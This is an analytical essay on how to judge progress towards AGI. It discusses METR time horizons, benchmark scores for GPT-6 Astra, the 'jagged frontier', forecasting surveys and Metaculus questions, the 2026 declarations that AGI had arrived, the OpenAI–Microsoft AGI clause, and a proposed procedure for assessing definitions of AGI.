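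The technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such data discredit forecasts based on METR's chart. He compares 80% horizons inside OpenAI and Google with horizons estimated from the same models' benchmark scores. The benchmark estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. His figures imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

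These large gaps don't come only from AI doing worse at real work. METR times outsiders, while OpenAI's tasks are for people who know its code. If an insider needs a fifth of an outsider's time, that alone accounts for a factor of five. Some research tasks may also be impossible, an objection that Naam discusses. If 15% of the delegated tasks can't be done, an agent that completes 90% of the others succeeds at only 76.5% overall, so it would have no 80% horizon.

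Naam's comparison also uses METR horizons inferred from Epoch AI's index, since METR has not listed horizons for many recent models. Even so, a factor of 33 is large enough to be good evidence against reading a benchmark horizon as the length of assignment a company can delegate without supervision.

Giving everyone the same task avoids the problem of researchers choosing what to delegate. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, assigned at random. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the level that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This result is for people working with AI on one task with a clear goal, not for AI working alone.

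### Three scores for one model

Astra's own scores vary almost as much as these studies do. OpenAI's launch announcement includes these results for GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83.0% | 97.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam (computer use) | 53.6% | 59.3% |
| AutomationBench (professional work) | 18.1% | 41.4% |

Percentages on different tests have no common unit, so Astra's scores don't show that it is more than twice as good at mathematics as at professional work. A benchmark's designers can make any model score 40% by choosing harder tasks, and without a human baseline, 41.4% on AutomationBench might be above or below what people would score.

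Epoch AI's index allows a fairer comparison for some fields. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering. If both scores use the same units as the main index, on which the best reasoning models have gained about 14 points a year, the six-point gap equals about five months of progress. Performance is still uneven, but much less so than the scores of 97.6% and 41.4% suggest. The gap in real work could be larger, because the index covers benchmarks and not whole jobs.

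A reliable model can also score low on long tasks with strict scoring. Suppose a job has 36 steps, a model gets each one right 97.6% of the time, and only a flawless result counts. If mistakes are independent, the model completes the job 42% of the time. With partial credit for each step, it would score 97.6%. A model that gets 95.4% of the steps right would complete the job only 18% of the time, so a small gain in reliability can more than double the score. The example is invented, and real agents can sometimes notice and repair their mistakes. But its completion rates are close to Astra's and Sol's scores, and it doesn't assume that either model lacks an ability the job requires.

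Giving a model several attempts at each task helps show whether it fails because it is unreliable or because it can't do the task. On SRE-Bench, where models work out what a program does without seeing its source code, OpenAI reports that Astra solved 88.0% of tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four, so most of its first-attempt failures were on tasks it could do. Sol solved 55.9% in one attempt and only 68.7% within four. If its failures had been random, it would have solved about 96% within four, so it was mostly failing at tasks it couldn't do. Similar figures for AutomationBench would show which kind of failure is more common there.

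Unclear goals also seem to lower agents' performance. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their results drop substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. It also observed Mythos 5 misreading subtle instructions and choosing poor measures of success on an open-ended research task. Agents can still fail when the goal is clear. Code that runs a model can be tested for speed and correct output, yet OpenAI's agents succeeded at only a quarter of tasks involving such code.

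If models lack some general ability, judgment is the best candidate, since both METR's and Epoch AI's tests found it weak. Weak judgment could hold back a model in almost any profession, because somebody has to decide which problem is worth solving and when the work is good enough. The three scores in the table can't establish by themselves that a general ability is missing. The AutomationBench score more than doubled from one model to the next, which suggests that ordinary improvements can raise much of what it measures.

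METR reached a similarly mixed assessment of a stronger model, Claude Mythos 5.2, in September. It found a substantial improvement on tasks with checkable results, but thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research and development.

### The jagged frontier

People often call this mixture of superhuman and poor results a jagged profile. The phrase "jagged technological frontier" comes from a 2023 experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. They randomly assigned the consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and some training in how to use it.

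One set of 18 tasks involved developing and marketing a new shoe. Consultants with GPT-4 completed about 12% more of these tasks than those without it, worked about 25% faster and produced better results. In another task, consultants used a spreadsheet and interview notes to recommend which of a company's brands to invest in. About 84% of those without AI got the right answer, compared with 60–70% of those with it. The interviews contained details that changed how to read the spreadsheet, and GPT-4's convincing but wrong advice misled people who would otherwise have noticed them.

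The experiment shows that professionals can't always tell when a task is beyond an AI's abilities, because it can look just as suitable as one the AI can do. It doesn't show how often such failures happen, since the researchers deliberately chose a task at which GPT-4 would fail.

In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, Gans (2026) compares an AI's knowledge to a bridge to explain why such gaps matter more than an average suggests. The bridge has pylons at the tasks the AI knows how to do and planks between them, which sag more on longer spans. If half the spans are 2 meters long and half are 8 meters, the average length is 5 meters. But a person crossing the bridge spends 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the average span they experience is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 meters, an effect statisticians call the inspection paradox.

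In the full model, the expected error at any point is the distance to one pylon times the distance to the other, divided by the length of the span. It is 2 in the middle of an 8-meter span and 0.5 in the middle of a 2-meter one. Averaged over a whole span, it equals a sixth of the length. A user gets this payoff from relying on the AI:

payoff = 1 − error / q

The value q is high when mistakes do little harm or are easy to catch. Not using the AI gives a payoff of zero. If q is 1, a user who can't tell the spans apart faces an average error of 6.8/6, or about 1.13, and should not use the AI. A user who judged the AI by the average span would expect an error of 5/6, or about 0.83, and would wrongly adopt it.

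Doubling the number of pylons would cut the spans to 1 and 4 meters and the average error to about 0.57. The same user should now rely on the AI for everything, even though the AI still spends as large a share of its time on tasks where it is relatively weak. Steady improvement can therefore have little effect on use for a long time and then suddenly have a large one. But a user who could see the pylons would have benefited from the original bridge by crossing only the short spans.

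Gans assumes that a user's tasks are spread evenly across the range of possible tasks and that better AI models keep the same pattern of gaps in ability. Neither has to be true. A lawyer who only summarizes contracts may never have a task that falls in a large gap, and developers can fill the gaps that customers complain about most. Gans's model explains how better average performance can coexist with surprising failures, but it doesn't show that those failures must persist.

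To show users where an AI may fall short at work, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, estimate its level on 18 abilities, such as working memory and understanding other people. They base the estimates on its results on benchmark questions that need different amounts of each ability. They then asked 410 employees in six fields how important each ability is in their work. The levels of the six AI systems they tested varied more between abilities than between model families, so changing suppliers may not remove a weakness.

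They argue that a weaker system with predictable failures can be more useful than a stronger one that fails unpredictably, because people know when to check it. Their suitability scores weight abilities by importance but don't set a minimum level, so a company would still have to run a trial to find out whether a system is good enough for a job.

### Why adoption is a poor measure of ability

The jobs companies give to AI are an imperfect substitute for artificial tests, because adoption depends on cost, law and habit as well as ability. Suppose an AI could do 70 of the 100 tasks in an office. For 20 of those 70, checking its work costs more than doing the task by hand. Another 15 must by law be done by licensed professionals, and the staff have never thought of using AI for 15 more. An observer would see AI doing 20 tasks and might greatly underestimate what it can do.

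Heavy use can overstate what AI can do. In October, OpenAI's researchers each ran agents for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays a day, and the median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. These figures measure activity rather than the quality of the work, and some of those interviewed complained of "AI slop" and poor research judgment. Few other employers would pay that much per person, so lower use elsewhere would be weak evidence that the agents couldn't do the work.

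Field experiments with random assignment can separate an AI's effect from many of these influences, but most of them measure how people perform when they use AI. Gans cites a study of customer-support workers in which an AI assistant raised average productivity, though the effect varied widely between workers and types of problem. This shows that the assistant is useful to workers, but it doesn't show whether the assistant could do their job without them.

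## Surveys, forecasts and declarations that AGI has arrived

A forecast of when AI will reach a given stage can be checked only if there is a rule, fixed in advance, for what counts as reaching it. The State of AI Report, which the investor Nathan Benaich publishes every autumn, gave no such rule in October 2026 when it listed "AGI 2027" as the last of its nine predictions for the next 12 months. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, notes that Benaich grades the previous year's predictions in each report, and that he counted two of the last ten as right, five as partly right and three as wrong. Without a definition of AGI, he could defend almost any grade for the new prediction.

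### Two questions on Metaculus

Metaculus, a website where people forecast the answers to set questions, does write such rules. Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) asks for the date when someone announces a single system that can do four things:

1. Pass a Turing test, in which judges chat with a machine and with people and try to tell them apart, at the standard of the Loebner Prize's silver award.
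2. Score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, which are sentences where it takes common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to.
3. Reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data.
4. Learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, at which MuZero scored zero, and explore all 24 rooms within the equivalent of 100 hours of play.

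Anthony Aguirre, the physicist who grades general-purpose AI from human-competitive to full AGI, wrote this question. A second question has stricter criteria. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test that includes text, images and sound, and use a robot body to assemble a detailed model car from instructions. It must also average 90% on MMLU, with at least 75% in every subject, and solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems on the first try.

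Under the rules that Our World in Data (2023) reproduced, a demonstration can settle the first question, and so can a "confident credible statement" from the developers that their system meets the four criteria. If people disagree, the question's author and two AI experts vote. Manifold, a play-money prediction market, gives almost the same rules for the second question. A company can't settle either question just by announcing that it has built AGI, because it has to state that its system meets those criteria.

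Both questions were still open in mid-2026, when Metaculus had about 1,800 forecasters on the first and 1,900 on the second. Their median dates have moved in different directions:

| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI | Fuller general AI |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | February 2027 | not compared |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| Mid-2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

Ethan Mollick, a business professor, thought in February 2026 that only the Atari game remained. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reports that he credited GPT-4.5 with passing the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 with the SAT. The question requires a single model to pass all the tests. This matters less than it would for Deep Blue and AlphaFold, because newer language models usually keep the skills of older ones. The limit on SAT exams in the training data may be a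 bigger obstacle, since a model trained on much of the internet has probably seen more than the nine allowed. The question could therefore stay open long after a model has the abilities it was meant to test, and its median date partly reflects how long forecasters expect it to take for someone to run the test properly.

In mid-2026, the median forecast on a third Metaculus question was that superintelligence would arrive 28 months after weakly general AI. Counting from September 2027, that gives January 2030, ten months before the median date for the fuller general AI. Medians from separate questions don't add up exactly, and fewer people answered the third one, but forecasters apparently don't treat these questions as successive stages. One possible reason is that the fuller general AI must be able to assemble a model car, and a superintelligence might outthink everyone before robotic hands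 are good enough to do that.

### What AI researchers expected

The largest survey of AI researchers is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024). In October 2023 they wrote to people who had recently published at any of five leading AI conferences or in one journal, and offered them $50 to take part. 2,778 people replied, about 15% of those contacted. Grace and colleagues had run similar surveys in 2016 and 2022.

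The survey asked about human-level AI in two ways. Some respondents estimated when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", which it calls high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Others estimated when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply, which it calls full automation of labor. Both questions were about feasibility, not adoption. Both thresholds are far above the median-human standard for AGI.

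| Survey | HLMI, 10% chance | HLMI, 50% chance | Full automation, 10% chance | Full automation, 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 2036 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2050 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 |

The two 2023 medians are 69 years apart, although a machine that could do every task could presumably do every job. Grace and colleagues don't know what explains the gap. Respondents who got the occupation question had first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, and thinking about concrete cases may have made them more cautious.

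The forecasts also depended on how the question was asked. Half the respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI. The other half gave its probability within 10, 20 and 40 years. The first group's answers put a 50% chance 17 years away, compared with 34 years for the second group, so the published date of 2047 combines forecasts of about 2040 and 2057. A difference of a few years between two surveys means little unless both asked the question in the same way.

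### Checking the forecasts

Grace and colleagues also asked about 39 narrower tasks. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could get AI to do it within a year, should it choose to. Some of the results can already be compared with events:

| Task | Even odds, as forecast in 2023 | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Write simple, readable Python code, such as a sorting program | 2025 | probably feasible when the survey ran |
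| Find and patch a security flaw in widely used open-source software | within ten years | AI found nearly a thousand flaws in the Linux kernel and drafted patches |
| Routinely prove theorems fit for top journals, and choose which theorems to prove | 2045 | AI does the proving, but its choice of theorems is in doubt |
| Solve a long-standing mathematical problem from a list, with no further human input | 2050 | done in 2026 |

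The first row draws on a comment on *The case for AGI by 2030*, which cites the Python forecast as a sign that the experts underestimated AI's abilities.

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis fits the last row well, and AI took about three years to do what the researchers had expected to take 27. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis does not satisfy that row, because a mathematician guided the work.

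They also seem to have got the order of the milestones wrong, expecting AI to produce publishable theorems routinely five years before it solved a famous problem. But most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt, so they are good evidence that AI can prove theorems and much weaker evidence that it can decide which ones are worth proving. An AI that reaches one milestone early may therefore not have passed the supposedly easier ones.

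Two years later, a different group of experts was still too cautious. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a median forecast of a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. A result in 2026 is consistent with that forecast, but spreading the 60% evenly over 15 years would give each year only a 4% chance.

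Forecasts for the next few months have often been too low as well. According to *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*, OpenAI's o3 scored 24% on FrontierMath in December 2024, already beating the median forecast for the end of 2025. In spring 2026, the median expert on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) forecast that the longest 80% time horizon METR would report by the end of the year would be 3.4 hours. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) notes that METR published a figure of 3.1 hours before the survey closed. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, which describes an earlier round, also found that AI benchmark results had outpaced most panelists' near-term forecasts.

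However, in 2026 these checks can show that a forecast for 2045 was too late, if AI has already done the task, but not yet that it was too early. The forecasts for the survey's harder physical tasks cannot yet be judged. Respondents expected AI to need 17 years before it could wire a new house, and progress in mathematics does little to show whether that is too long. Another task was to beat the best Go players after training on only as many games as they have played. Grace and colleagues estimate that Lee Sedol had played 50,000 games and AlphaGo a hundred million. So although AlphaGo won earlier than people expected in 2015, it came nowhere near completing this task.

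### Did early milestones bring AGI forecasts forward?

The median date for HLMI moved by one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, a period in which AlphaZero mastered three board games, AlphaFold 2 predicted protein structures and GPT-3 came out. It moved 13 years earlier in the next survey, 14 months later, after ChatGPT and GPT-4 had come out. But forecasts for the 32 narrower tasks in both that survey and the 2022 one moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. The researchers surveyed can't have reached their new date for HLMI just by combining their forecasts for the tasks.

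One sensible explanation is that a chatbot that attempts almost any task is better evidence of breadth than another specialist program. But ChatGPT also got far more publicity than AlphaFold, and the surveys can't separate the two effects.

Individual forecasters don't react consistently to milestones either. In July 2025, language models reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) compared prominent forecasters who had published at least two dated predictions, and found that only one, Benjamin Todd, moved to an earlier date during 2025, while several moved later. From January to April 2026, everyone who changed their forecast moved it earlier, which FutureSearch links to rapid progress at Anthropic.

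The most famous proofs came after these surveys. In November 2026, Dwarkesh Patel moved his forecast much earlier, partly because of these proofs. Ege Erdil had seen the same results but still expected full automation to take far longer.

Forecasters can disagree this much because benchmark results don't settle how close AGI is. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected HLMI by 2030 and people who expected it later were about equally good at predicting that year's progress. Those with later dates did slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance. Erdil and forecasters such as Eli Lifland, whose median for AGI was then about 2031, differ largely in what they expect to follow from better scores. AGI may be close if high scores soon translate into faster AI research, but otherwise a model can keep passing tests without bringing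 AGI much nearer.

### Stages based on automating AI research

Some forecasters avoid the word AGI and define stages by how much AI research AI can do. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, used four in its 2025 scenario "AI 2027":

1. A superhuman coder does the coding part of AI research like a company's best engineer, but about 30 times faster and in many copies.
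2. A superhuman AI researcher does the best human researcher's whole job, including deciding which experiments to run.
3. A superintelligent AI researcher is vastly better at that job than any human.
4. An artificial superintelligence is much better than the best human at every cognitive task.

Only the fourth stage requires generality. An AI at the third stage, much like a seed AI, could still be poor at medicine. The forecast depends on the claim that automated researchers would quickly supply the missing abilities.

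The scenario ran through all four stages in about a year, beginning in early 2027. Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates later during 2025, then reversed part of that change in early 2026. According to Lee, Kokotajlo forecast in April 2026 that the first stage, which the project now calls an automated coder, would arrive in 2028.

OpenAI has set itself similar goals. It aimed to have an "automated research intern" by September 2026, said that month that it had succeeded, and now aims for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI itself judged whether it had met the first goal, and "intern" is a flexible standard. Supervisors would disagree about whether its agents' October success rates are acceptable for an intern.

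The step from coder or intern to researcher will probably depend on judgment, where current models are weak. Faster coding would help only if it also helped people, or the models themselves, find out how to train better judgment.

### Short forecasts beside long ones

| Forecaster | When made | What the forecast is about | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| State of AI Report | October 2026 | AGI, not defined | 2027 |
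| Kokotajlo | April 2026 | AI replaces an AI company's coders | 2028 |
| Patel | November 2026 | AI matches the best experts in every field | by 2030 |
| Metaculus | mid-2026 | the fuller of its two AGI questions | 2030 |
| Erdil | November 2026 | full automation | 2040 |
| Grace and colleagues | late 2023 | machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | spring 2026 | AI outperforms top professionals at desk work | 2050 |

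The LEAP experts' forecast, in the last row, has the most exact definition. An AI would have to outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It would also have to be on sale at no more than five times the cost of human labor.

The median year of 2050 is conditional on most of the panel agreeing before 2100 that such an AI exists, and the median expert gave that an 80% chance. Together, these answers imply only about a 40% chance by 2050. Going by the experts' 75% point of 2065, the chance would reach 50% around 2057.

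The forecasts vary partly because they use different definitions. In a survey from 2012 and 2013, the median forecast for AI that could do most professions as well as a typical person was 2040 to 2050 (Bostrom and Müller, 2025, *Future progress in artificial intelligence*). LEAP's date is at the late end of that range, but it is for far more capable AI, so the similar dates do not mean that 13 years of progress left experts' expectations unchanged.

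*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, from the research organization RAND, finds that much disagreement remains even when people agree on a definition of AGI. Colleagues with similar training still reach very different conclusions from the same data. It also finds that surveys, prediction platforms and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates. This shared shift is some evidence that AGI is nearer than people used to think, but it is weaker evidence than it seems because the forecasters all read the same news. FutureSearch adds that good forecasters shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next revision, since anyone who expects to move their date earlier next year already has a reason to move it now.

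### September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, called the release the beginning of "the AGI era" and added, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Three days later Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, posted that "AGI has arrived". 虎嗅网's *事实上，AGI不会按照我们想象的方式到来* (2026) observes that the surrounding sentences were about Nvidia's products, namely the systems OpenAI had used to train Astra and 400,000 more GPUs about to come online. Huang may be right, but he has a commercial interest in the claim because Nvidia sells the hardware used to train these models.

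The same article counts Elon Musk as a third person announcing AGI that week, but Musk had predicted that by the end of 2027 AI would be able to do all work that doesn't involve physically changing the world.

A week after the release, the AGI Society, which is linked to the field's main conference series, published a review. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) points out that neither Brockman nor Huang gave a definition, a test or a threshold. The society therefore compared Astra with tests that researchers had proposed since Turing's imitation game of 1950. They include:

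- the Lovelace Test, in which a machine has to create something its designers can't explain from its design
- the Coffee Test, in which a robot has to make coffee in an unfamiliar home
- the Robot Student Test, in which a machine has to earn a university degree as a student would
- the Employment Test, in which a machine has to do the jobs that people do for pay.

For the imitation game and the Lovelace Test, the society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models. Astra had not been tested directly on some of the other abilities. Its strongest result was on ARC-AGI-3, but ARC Prize does not regard saturating that benchmark as proof of AGI.

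The society also warned against crediting Astra with another system's work. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result within days of the two statements, but a stronger internal model had found the proof, and Astra helped formalize and check it.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of claims about AI, answered Huang with a list of ten tasks that he and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, had drawn up for the end of 2027. They agreed that success at eight would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. An AI would have to:

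1. follow a new film, and explain its characters and plot
2. do the same for a new novel
3. write short biographies without making things up
4. learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours
5. write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases
6. write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description
7. write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize
8. write screenplays good enough for an Oscar
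9. make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize
10. turn proofs written in ordinary language into a form that a computer can check.

Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score is good evidence that it can do the video game task. Its work on the Navier–Stokes proof is relevant to the tenth task, but that task covers arbitrary proofs, and the Lean version of this one is disputed. Tasks 7 to 9 require prize-worthy work with little or no human help, and an AI that completed the other seven tasks would still need at least one of these three. Most people would fail all three and several of the others, so this is a demanding test of human-level ability. One advantage of the test is that a critic and a more optimistic forecaster agreed on it before they knew the results.

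Forrester, which called Astra a "competent AGI", also used a definition it had published 13 months earlier. Its claim that this had come a year before anybody thought remotely possible was less careful, since in June 2025 Metaculus forecasters had put a 25% chance on weakly general AI by that November.

Researchers who had worked on AGI for decades also disagreed with one another. Musser reports that Ben Goertzel uses Astra and finds that it lacks a creative spark and only does faster what he could do himself. Goertzel means this as a criticism, but a machine that could do everything he can, only faster, would be a weak superintelligence in Bostrom's 1998 sense. Joscha Bach objects to how much today's models consume. He thinks a truly intelligent system would learn and reason better than people after reading far less than they do. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who thinks AGI arrived years ago, calls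 language an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a machine that masters it gains a much broader ability. The three could agree about every detail of Astra's performance and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

### A contract that depended on AGI

For several years, a great deal of money also depended on whether AGI had arrived. When Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019, the companies agreed that Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology would not extend to AGI. OpenAI's board would decide when a system met the definition of AGI in the company's charter, so the board's decision could end Microsoft's access to the technology.

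On October 28, 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft changed the procedure for declaring AGI. According to 虎嗅网, OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to confirm it. Confirmation would end OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments to Microsoft. It would also end Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise last until 2030. Microsoft's license to models and products would run until 2032 whatever the panel decided, and would now include models built after AGI.

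In a joint statement in February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said that the definition and the procedure had not changed. On April 27, they dropped the trigger. OpenAI will now pay Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, regardless of its technical progress, and Microsoft keeps a non-exclusive license until 2032.

Brockman, OpenAI's president, spoke a little over four months after that. Under the October terms, a formal declaration would have started a review by a panel of outside experts. Microsoft would likely have demanded good evidence, because it had income to lose. By September, Brockman could say that AGI had arrived without affecting the contract. He may have been sincere, but his remark is weaker evidence than a declaration that had to pass the panel's review. The panel never ruled on a claim, so nobody knows how it would have applied OpenAI's definition.

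### An empty concept, or a nearby one?

The dispute has led some people to conclude that "AGI" has no useful meaning. The contract gives this view some support, since two companies with strong reasons and the legal resources to define the term chose fixed dates instead. Sam Altman has also questioned how useful the term is.

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving has offered a different explanation, which is that people argue most about a vague boundary when they are close to it. He compares progress towards AGI to a family's drive to Paris. The family doesn't need to know where the city begins while it is still 300 kilometers away. Near the ring road, one child says they have arrived and another says that the suburbs don't count. Paris is still a meaningful concept despite their disagreement, which will end when they reach the Louvre.

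This is a good reply to anyone who concludes that the concept of AGI is meaningless just because people disagree about it. Deep Blue was clearly not an AGI, even without an exact threshold. But whether a model that can prove theorems, write software and learn new games is an AGI depends on the details of the definition.

Arguments about whether AGI has arrived are weaker evidence that it is close if people define AGI differently. Legg's "minimal AGI" covers what most people can do, Chollet's definition is about learning efficiently, and LEAP's requires AI to beat top professionals in every desk job at a limited price. A system can be close to meeting one of these definitions and far from meeting another. The arguments of 2026 are therefore some evidence that AI is close to the lower thresholds, but the LEAP experts could accept that and keep their date of 2050.

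Loud arguments can also have other causes. Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig declared in 2023 that AGI had already arrived, and companies gain attention and investment from such claims whether or not AGI is close. How the dispute changes as models improve will be a better test of Irving's view. If the problem is that "AGI" is vague, the dispute should fade once systems pass every reasonable threshold. If people keep inventing new requirements for systems that meet all the old ones, they are using the term for something other than a level of capability.

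### A procedure for judging claims

In June 2026, Aguilera Briones proposed a procedure, DAF-AGI, intended to make such disputes manageable without choosing a single definition. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) argues that the main definitions measure different quantities, so more evidence about AI systems can't be expected to settle which one is right. DAF-AGI is meant for governments and other organizations that must decide whether somebody else's definition is good enough to use in public decisions.

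It has two parts. The first scores a definition on five criteria for how well it could settle a public dispute. This includes identifying what the definition leaves unstated. For example, "better than the average human" doesn't specify which humans, which tasks, or how much time and help each side gets. The second part is an audit of who wrote the definition, who gains from a particular verdict, who certifies the result, whether outsiders can verify it, and who may revise it.

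Aguilera Briones tried the procedure on a typical claim, that current AI is AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks:

| Kind of definition | Does the claim pass? |
|---|---|
| Performance on tasks | yes |
| Levels of performance and generality, as at Google DeepMind | no |
| A battery based on human psychology, as in *A Definition of AGI* | no |
| Efficiency at learning new skills, as in Chollet's work | no |
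| Economic value | undecided without evidence that AI replaces labor |
| The view that AGI is not a useful category | no verdict |

Those answers rely on evidence from 2024 and 2025. For the row on learning new skills, Aguilera Briones cites the best 2025 competition score on ARC puzzles. The 2026 winner scored far higher, so anyone repeating the exercise today would have to reconsider that row.

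The procedure has had little testing. Aguilera Briones alone chose, scored and applied the definitions, and says that other people still need to try the procedure and see whether their scores agree. The procedure also isn't neutral, because someone who doesn't care who wrote a definition will see no point in the audit.

Even so, the audit shows a difference between the contract and the September declarations. Under the October 2025 terms, OpenAI had written the definition of AGI and stood to gain from declaring that it had been met, but independent experts had to verify the declaration. Huang also had an interest in the answer, but his statement included no definition that anyone could check it against.
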